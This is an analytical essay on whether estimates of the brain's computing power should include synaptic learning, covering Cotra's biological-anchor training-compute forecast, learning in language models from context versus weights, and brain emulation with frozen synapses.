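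The argument for counting evolution as part of training is that a newborn's brain is much better prepared than a network with random weights. Cotra suggests that babies may be born with some grasp of faces, the structure of language and how objects behave. She also thinks natural selection improved how brains learn over hundreds of millions of generations, by shaping their layout, their motivation and attention, and their rules for changing synapses.

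This could explain why people need so little experience to learn. Reading GPT-3's training text at human speed would take about 100 lifetimes of 32 years. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of play. If a human lifetime is all the training the brain gets, people must have a far better learning method than these programs, and the origin of that method needs explaining.

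But treating evolution's total compute as the amount needed to produce intelligence leads to odd results. AlphaStar took about 1e23 FLOP to train, which Cotra calculates is less than evolution used in one second. By that standard, it should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons. She also notes that evolution was wasteful. The size of animal populations depended on what their environment could support, not on how many animals it took to evolve a better brain, and which animals survived was often a matter of luck.

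The size of the genome is a very strong reason to think that evolution didn't set the weights. It is a much weaker reason to dismiss evolution as a search for a good learning rule and a good starting layout, since a short program can describe both. The closest counterpart in machine learning is developers trying out designs and settings before the final run. That might multiply the computation by 5, whereas Cotra's total for evolution is 1e17 times the computation of a lifetime. But this comparison overstates the gap, because the factor of 5 leaves out the decades of other people's experiments that developers also build on.

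Whether synaptic learning counts as training or inference compute depends on whether we treat a lifetime or evolution as the brain's training. If a lifetime is training, synaptic changes are extra computation for each example, like the backward pass in machine learning. If evolution is training, a lifetime is one use of the trained system, and synaptic changes are part of what that system does. An estimate of the brain's inference compute then has to include them.

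Cotra holds a version of this second view. She thinks a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, which hand-written learning algorithms can't do. Developers might get there through meta-learning, in which an ordinary training run searches for a model with its own, better way of learning. The training run then corresponds to evolution, and running the trained model corresponds to a person's life.

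Equating synaptic learning with training makes sense only if a human lifetime is the right comparison for a training run. People who think evolution trained the brain have an even stronger reason to include learning when they estimate the compute needed to run a brain.

### From brain FLOP/s to training FLOP

Earlier forecasts compared the brain's computing power directly with that of available hardware. Cotra instead uses it to estimate the size of a model, and then estimates how much computation it would take to train a model of that size. Her formula is:

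training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the number of FLOPs needed to run the model for one subjective second, meaning a second of thought at human speed.
- P is the number of weights.
- K × P^α is the number of examples the model has to learn from. In her worked example, K is 1,700 and α is 0.8, so a model with ten times as many weights needs about six times as many examples.
- H is the length of an example in subjective seconds, or how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well.

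For example, she considers a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person. She assumes that an example lasts an hour, since that is roughly how long it takes to see whether someone is learning a game. The model has 3e9 weights, which makes it larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, and takes 1e11 FLOP per second to run. It therefore needs 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8, or about 6.5e10, examples. Multiplying by 3,600 seconds per example and 1e11 FLOP per second gives about 2e25 FLOP.

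For transformative AI, she starts with 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain and raises it to 1e16 because the designs available in 2020 might be less efficient than the brain's. She then divides by about 30 to get roughly 3e14 weights. A typical network does between 1 and 100 FLOPs per weight each time it runs, and she expects it to run 0.1 to 10 times per second. She bases the second range partly on Carlsmith's review of how often synapses receive spikes.

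The biggest uncertainty is H. Developers can check a next-word prediction almost immediately, but a model that is learning how to learn might have to act for months before they could tell whether it was improving. Cotra therefore calculates separate results for short, medium and long examples, and adds three estimates that use biology in other ways. The table shows all six with the probability she gave each.

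| Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One lifetime of brain activity, times about 1,000 | 1e27 | 5% |
| Brain-sized model, examples of about half a minute | 1e31 | 20% |
| As many weights as the genome has bytes, examples lasting years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized model, examples of about 9 hours | 3e34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized model, examples of about a year | 1e38 | 15% |
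| All of evolution | 1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that training takes more computation than any of these. All the figures are for 2020 algorithms. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the forecast, explains that better algorithms make each training FLOP more valuable.

Cotra multiplies the lifetime total by 1,000, mainly because the models of 2020 needed much more experience than people do. She thinks the result is probably still too low, because it implies a good chance that companies could already have afforded to build transformative AI, and none had. Adjusting for this raised her median to 1e28.

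Byrnes disagrees in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, arguing that her reasons for ruling out the low numbers wouldn't apply to AI that uses learning algorithms like the brain's. He has a point, since the amount of data today's networks need is weak evidence of how much a different algorithm would need. But someone has to find that algorithm first, and the lifetime total doesn't include any computation for the search.

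### Counting learning twice, or not at all

Cotra's formula multiplies the computation needed to run the model by the length of its training, with no factor for the backward pass. It therefore treats learning from an example as no more work than processing it. For GPT-3, that would give 3.5e11 FLOPs per token times 3e11 tokens, or 1.05e23 FLOPs, which is a third of the actual figure. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* simplifies further and multiplies the number of weights by the number of examples, which gives a sixth of the actual figure.

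These omissions matter little compared with the length of the examples, which can shift the median from 1e31 to 1e38. Cotra's increase from 1e15 to 1e16 may also be large enough to cover a factor of 3, although she made it for a different reason.

Whether learning is missing from the result depends on what the brain estimate already included. Suppose that signaling takes 1e15 FLOP/s and learning takes another 2e15, for a learning factor of 3. There are four ways to calculate a lifetime total:

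| Brain estimate | Multiplied by 3 for the backward pass? | FLOP over 1e9 seconds | How often it counts learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e15, signaling only | No | 1e24 | Never |
| 1e15, signaling only | Yes | 3e24 | Once |
| 3e15, signaling and learning | No | 3e24 | Once |
| 3e15, signaling and learning | Yes | 9e24 | Twice |

Cotra's method resembles the third row, because she starts from a figure that Carlsmith meant to cover learning and doesn't multiply by 3. This works for a lifetime total. But the same figure also sets her estimate of the computation needed to run the finished model. If that model keeps its weights fixed, the figure is too high, because it includes learning that the model doesn't do.

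The mistake gets worse when the brain estimate also determines the size of the model. Cotra notes that making F ten times larger makes the training total about 100 times larger, because a larger F means more weights, which require more training examples. If including learning triples F, the formula also triples the number of weights, even though calculating changes to a synapse doesn't create more synapses. With α at 0.8, the number of examples grows 3^0.8, or about 2.4, times, and the total grows 3^1.8, or about 7, times. Adding a factor of 3 for the backward pass would bring the increase to about 22 times, although learning should only have tripled the total.

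A safer method is to count synapses to get the number of weights, estimate F from signaling alone, and multiply F by 3 if the model learns by backpropagation.

Counting learning twice can be correct when there are two learning processes. In meta-learning, the model changes itself while it runs, and a training run also changes it from outside. If the model's own learning triples the computation, and backpropagating through all of it triples the total again, training takes nine times as much computation as signaling alone. An estimate that uses evolution as the comparison should therefore keep synaptic learning in F and still add the backward pass.

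### A brain has no separate training phase

Developers usually finish training a model before they let people use it. Most deployed models then keep their weights fixed, although they can still use what a user tells them during a conversation. A brain keeps learning while it acts, so the 1e9 seconds in the lifetime total are also 1e9 seconds of seeing, walking and talking.

With the numbers above, 3e24 FLOP covers both a person's learning over 32 years and everything the person does in that time. An equivalent model would take 3e24 FLOP to train and another 1e24 to run for 32 years with fixed weights. But developers can copy a trained model as often as they like, while every child has to start again, so a comparison of one person with one copy of a model depends heavily on how many copies share the training compute.

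Brains also can't get more experience the way models can. A commenter on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra's follow-up to her forecast, points out that doubling a brain's data would mean doubling its lifespan or the rate at which its neurons handle information. A developer can often collect more text. Because training compute is 6ND, a model with a tenth of the weights can learn from ten times the data for the same compute. The brain may have so many synapses partly because it has to learn from little experience, in which case an equally capable model could be much smaller.

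People also differ from deep learning programs in the order of their experiences. The programs usually draw examples at random from a fixed collection, so each batch is a fair sample of the whole. A person has experiences one at a time, and each tends to resemble the one before. Under these conditions, deep learning networks forget what they learned earlier. When Leadholm and colleagues taught their vision transformer a series of tasks, they stopped training on each new task once the network reached 90 percent accuracy, because aiming higher made the forgetting worse.

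So a brain-like learner may need both a backward pass during use and a mechanism that protects old memories, such as Benna and Fusi's chain of hidden variables. That mechanism could raise the learning factor well above 3.

### Systems that learn during use

Some recent systems do combine learning and use. Leadholm and colleagues' system, Monty, moves a simulated sensor over an object and stores what it detects at each place in a three-dimensional model. Learning about a cup changes only the model of the cup, so Monty can add new objects without overwriting the others. After exploring 77 household objects in 14 positions each, it recognised 98.6 percent of them in the same positions and 93 percent in new ones.

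Monty learns by associating the things it senses and has no backward pass, so the factor of 3 doesn't apply to it. But it isn't a good guide to the brain's learning factor, because it stores explicit three-dimensional models and its designers aimed to copy the organisation of the cortex rather than the details of its synapses.

In tests on spiking networks, Luboeinski and colleagues found that plasticity slowed runs by a factor of 1.2 to 3.7. These slowdowns are far closer to a learning factor of 3 than to the billionfold gap for ResNet-152, because the runs with and without plasticity covered the same stretch of activity.

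A language model that learned from every token it processed would also need only a modest amount of arithmetic. A model of GPT-3's size needs 3.5e11 FLOPs to process a token with fixed weights and about 1e12 to learn from it by simple gradient descent. Adam, a more elaborate method, would raise this to 3e12 if the weights changed after every token. Memory could be the greater obstacle, because many users can share one copy of a model with fixed weights, but a model that learned separately from each user would have to store a set of weight changes for each one. At two bytes per weight, a full copy of GPT-3's weights takes 350 gigabytes.

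## When should an estimate include learning?

Most language models in use have fixed weights and still do a lot of useful work. An estimate of the brain's computing power could likewise leave out learning if the work doesn't require lasting changes to synapses. Whether it does depends on what someone wants the computer to do and for how long.

### Learning as one of the brain's tasks

Carlsmith argues for including every kind of learning because he wants a number of FLOP/s that would be enough for any task the human brain can perform. Those tasks include learning to do something new, sometimes over a long period.

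Tasks that we wouldn't normally call learning can still depend on it. One of his examples is reading a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and writing a competent review within a week. The reviewer has to remember on Friday what she read on Monday, after several nights' sleep. His other examples are solving a complex software problem within an hour and answering new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition within six hours.

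But Carlsmith defines a task by its inputs and outputs. A computer succeeds if it produces a good review by the deadline, however it remembers the paper. It could simply store the text. So the estimate has to include some way of learning, but not necessarily the brain's way. Simulating plasticity would presumably work, but if a method that takes less computation also works, the computer needs only that much.

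His definition also treats each task separately. The computer needs enough FLOP/s for the hardest task, but it doesn't have to be ready for all of them at once. Someone who cares about a shorter list of tasks only needs enough for the hardest one on that list, which may involve no learning.

### Tasks already learned or soon over

Carlsmith also gives the two main reasons for leaving learning out. Many tasks, such as tying shoes, require little learning once a person knows how to do them. Others end before the slower kinds of plasticity can affect them.

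The first reason is sound for a single performance of a practised skill. Synapses keep changing while someone ties a shoe, but a simulation can ignore those changes if nobody needs what the brain would have learned from them. The reason is less convincing for longer activities, because even a familiar skill often involves new details. A driver on her usual route may still have to remember that a warning light came on ten minutes ago.

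To apply the second reason, we need to know how short a task has to be. Bi and Poo's experiments imply a change of 0.7 percent per pairing, so one pairing per second would change a synapse by about 2 percent in three seconds. That probably overestimates the change in a living brain, where most spikes don't arrive with the timing needed to produce it. Bi and Poo measured the change 20 to 30 minutes after the pairings, so their results don't show how soon it appears. Leaving out long-term plasticity seems safe for tasks that last a few seconds, but doubtful once they last more than a few minutes.

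Short-term plasticity works within a task, so even the briefest task may need it. Neurons can also hold information by continuing to fire, as they might when someone repeats a telephone number to herself. The signaling estimate already includes that firing. Long-term plasticity is needed when information must survive an interruption.

### Amnesia and frozen synapses

Henry Molaison's case seems at first to show how much a person can do without learning. In 1953, the surgeon William Scoville treated Molaison's severe epilepsy by removing much of his hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, and nearby tissue. Afterward, Molaison could form few new long-term memories, a condition called anterograde amnesia, although he kept many of his old ones. He could hold a conversation and reason, and he scored above average on an intelligence test, but he would forget a visitor within minutes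 of her leaving.

Molaison's synapses could still change after his surgery, so his case doesn't show that conversation and reasoning can happen without synaptic learning. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days of practice, even though he didn't remember doing it before, so the practice had lastingly changed his brain. Scoville had removed tissue that people need to remember facts and events, but Molaison still had working regions for learning movements.

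Short-term plasticity presumably still worked throughout the rest of his brain too, as did any fast, lasting changes in his cortex. His conversations may have depended on both, so we can't tell from his case whether he could have conversed without them.

We can also infer almost nothing from the case about how much computation learning takes. If, for illustration, the missing tissue held 1 percent of his synapses and all synapses follow the same learning rule, simulating his brain would take 1 percent less computation for learning and roughly 1 percent less for signaling, so the learning factor would be the same as for anyone else.

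Molaison's case does show that a person can talk and think for several minutes without storing the events for later. He once kept a three-digit number in mind for about fifteen minutes by concentrating on it, then lost it when his attention shifted. This supports leaving the long-term storage of facts and events out of an estimate for a short, uninterrupted task. An experiment to test the effect of freezing synapses would have to block lasting change throughout a healthy brain without affecting signaling. Drugs can block some forms of plasticity, but they tend to alter signaling as well.

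### Language models and their context

Language models provide a stricter test, because developers can freeze every weight. *Nested Learning* (2025) compares these models to people with anterograde amnesia. A model can use what it learned in training and the text it is currently working with, called its context, but it forms no lasting memories after training. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) makes the same comparison and notes that what a model learns from its context disappears when the session ends. The comparison understates the models' limitations, since Molaison could still learn new skills.

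Within a session, though, models with fixed weights can learn things that were absent from their training. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CL-bench*, tested ten models on 1,899 tasks that depend on new or obscure material. A model might have to decide a case under the laws of a fictional country, or write code in an invented programming language. The best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent of the tasks, and the average was 17.2 percent. Without the material to read, a model solved fewer than 1 percent, so nearly all the successes depended on it.

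These numbers look worse than they are because a model has to meet every criterion to solve a task, and tasks average 16.6 yes-or-no criteria. If every task had 16.6 criteria and a model's failures were independent, a model that met 92 percent of the criteria would solve about 25 percent of the tasks. Failures probably cluster, so a model that solves 25 percent of the tasks likely meets less than 92 percent of the criteria. The ten models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

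Even so, the results show where learning from context tends to fail. Scores fell as the input got longer, and averaged only 11.8 percent on tasks that required a model to find a pattern in data or work within a simulated environment. More than half of each model's failed answers ignored something in the context, and at least 60 percent misapplied something. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), which tests whether models can work out rules in text games, found that some models did well while showing almost no grasp of the rule. On at least one task, they were most likely copying from earlier examples. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned something it could use elsewhere.

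Developers can make learning last by storing it outside the weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) whose weights stay fixed while they build an external memory from feedback on their work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts updates to such a memory as continual learning, along with updates to the weights. By that definition, a system with frozen weights can learn, but what it retains depends on how well it maintains its memory. *Learning on the Job* cites a finding that in-context memory loses 60 percent of its facts when a program condenses the context to make room, a process called compaction.

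Learning from context also takes computation. Imagine a model with GPT-3's dimensions, 96 layers that are each 12,288 numbers wide, but with room for a much longer context. Comparing a new token with an earlier one, and using the result, takes about 4 FLOPs per number in each layer, or 4.7 million in total. Eight hours of continuous talk at 150 words a minute is 72,000 words, or roughly 100,000 tokens. By the end of such a day, each new token would need:

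- 3.5e11 FLOPs for the model's fixed weights
- 4.7e11 FLOPs for comparisons with the day's earlier tokens

The computation per token has more than doubled, although no weight has changed. Learning from the token by gradient descent would add about 7e11 FLOPs, however much the model had already read. Comparing the token with earlier ones takes more than that after about 150,000 tokens, or a day and a half of talk. After 250 days of talk, the comparisons would take over 300 times as much computation as the fixed weights. Newer designs reduce this considerably, for example by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones. But learning from months of experience still seems to take less computation if the weights change.

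The model also stores a lot of new information. In the simplest design, each token adds 2 numbers per unit of width in each layer, so 100,000 tokens add 2.4e11 numbers, more than the 1.75e11 weights. A brain with frozen synapses would have no such store and could hold recent events only in its ongoing activity and in other quantities that fade quickly. The success of language models with fixed weights is therefore weak evidence that a frozen brain could learn a new task in an afternoon.

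### Would a trained brain need all its synapses?

If Marblestone is right that many of the brain's neurons and synapses are there to help it learn, a much smaller computation might approximate a skill the brain has already learned. Excluding learning could then lower an estimate by much more than the computation used for learning itself. In Open Philanthropy's notes, he adds that online learning, or learning from each experience as it arrives, might be the hard problem that requires so many neurons.

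In the earlier example with Izhikevich's neuron model, signaling and STDP together take 2.2e15 FLOP/s, for a learning factor of 1.6. Suppose a compact program could reproduce the brain's trained skills with a tenth of the signaling, or 1.4e14 FLOP/s. The full brain needs about 16 times that. Most of its signaling would then exist to support learning, so learning would account for most of the computation even though the learning factor is only 1.6.

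Some evidence from artificial networks fits this idea. Knight and colleagues' gesture-recognition networks needed only 5 percent of the possible connections. But they were already that sparse while they learned, so a network that can rewire itself may not need many more connections to learn a skill than to perform it. The networks were also small and learned one narrow task, which is far less than an adult knows.

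Paul Christiano gave Carlsmith a reason to expect smaller savings. He thought the brain would use most of its resources on at least some tasks and perform them almost as efficiently as possible. No compact program could save much computing power on those tasks. Carlsmith's estimate has to cover the hardest task, so it might not fall at all, even if most everyday skills could run on far less.

Marblestone's suggestion is therefore most useful for estimates for particular skills. If the extra synapses are there to help the brain learn, a program without them will probably be worse at learning, so someone who uses the lower signaling figure can't just add 8 FLOPs per spike for STDP and assume that the result will learn like a person. Finding the compact program would also take computation, which an estimate in FLOP/s doesn't include.

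### An emulated person without plasticity

An emulated person is a harder case because the right answers aren't enough. Zanichelli and colleagues require an emulation to behave like the original brain for the same internal reasons. They contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would probably make one up, while a true emulation would recall the memory or report that it was missing. An accurate emulation with frozen synapses could pass this test on childhood memories but fail when asked about this morning.

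Long-term plasticity hardly matters in the first second, because at the firing rates Carlsmith uses, an average synapse carries at most one spike in that time, which would barely change its weight. Short-term plasticity matters more. Without it, some circuits would be too active during rapid bursts and others too quiet, and these errors could spread from neuron to neuron. The person's speech or movements might go wrong almost immediately.

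Over an hour, each synapse carries 360 to 3,600 spikes, compared with the 60 pairings that Bi and Poo needed for a large change. An emulation with short-term but no lasting plasticity might begin a conversation normally, but like Molaison, it would forget new information once the subject changed. Unlike Molaison, it couldn't get better at anything through practice. It also couldn't correct errors in its own construction. Real neurons adjust their excitability and their synapses when they become too active or too quiet, which might compensate for slightly wrong synaptic weights in a living brain. Without these adjustments, small errors in the emulation's measured weights might persist.

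After a year without synaptic learning, the emulated person would have no lasting memory of anything since the scan. She couldn't learn a colleague's name, get used to a bereavement or permanently change her mind. She could leave herself notes, but each day she would read them as if someone else had written them. Changes in wiring also matter over a year. Carlsmith cites a study of one region of the adult mouse cortex in which 26 percent of dendritic spines disappeared over 18 months and new ones formed, equal to 19 percent of the original number. A year-long emulation should include this turnover, which takes very little computation.

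The other kinds of plasticity take more computation, but still a moderate amount. With the same 1e14 synapses, signaling and short-term plasticity together take about 2.7e15 FLOP/s, which might be enough for the first second. Adding a three-factor rule brings the total to 4.5e15 FLOP/s. If protecting old memories for a year takes something like Benna and Fusi's chain of ten variables, used with STDP instead of the three-factor rule, the total is about 1.2e16 FLOP/s. These figures assume that a program needs to update synapses only when spikes arrive.

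Accuracy may be a bigger problem than computation. Suppose a learning rule strengthens a synapse by 0.01 percent too much at each spike, and the synapse carries one spike per second. The error is negligible after a second, but after an hour the synapse is 43 percent too strong, and after a day it would be thousands of times too strong if nothing limited its growth. Real synapses have limits, and other processes counteract such drift, but an emulation would need to model those correctly too. Over a few minutes, an emulation with frozen long-term weights could be closer to the original person than one with a slightly wrong learning rule.

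Nobody knows how accurate the learning rules would have to be for the result to remain recognisably the same person. Zanichelli and colleagues leave personality preservation out of their report. Carlsmith's definition of performing a task excludes continuity with a particular person, so he did not intend his figure of 1e15 FLOP/s to answer this question.

### Choosing by purpose

A day's work in a new job requires more learning than tying a shoe but less than living for a year. By the afternoon, a new employee has to remember names, instructions and her mistakes from the morning. An estimate based on the brain's own methods should therefore include long-term plasticity, probably with a rule that responds to reward or surprise. It can leave out the growth of new connections and the mechanisms that protect memories for years. If only the quality of the work matters, a model might be able to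 learn from context instead, since a day's conversation fits in its context window. *CL-bench* suggests that models in 2025 did this unreliably.

A forecast of training compute needs to count learning for a different reason, because the work of training is part of what it predicts. The forecaster should count that work only once, as part of the training method.

| Purpose | Include learning? | Kinds to include | Kinds to leave out |
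|---|---|---|---|
| One brief, familiar task | Barely | Short-term plasticity, unless the figure for transmission already covers it | Long-term plasticity, changes in excitability and rewiring |
| A day's work in a new job | Yes | Short-term and long-term plasticity, including rules that respond to reward | Rewiring and the protection of memories for years |
| An emulated person who lives for months or years | Yes | All kinds, including rewiring and changes in excitability | None, although the rarest changes add almost nothing |
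| A forecast of training compute | Yes, once | The training method, such as a factor of 3 for backpropagation | Synaptic plasticity, unless the finished model must also learn while it runs |
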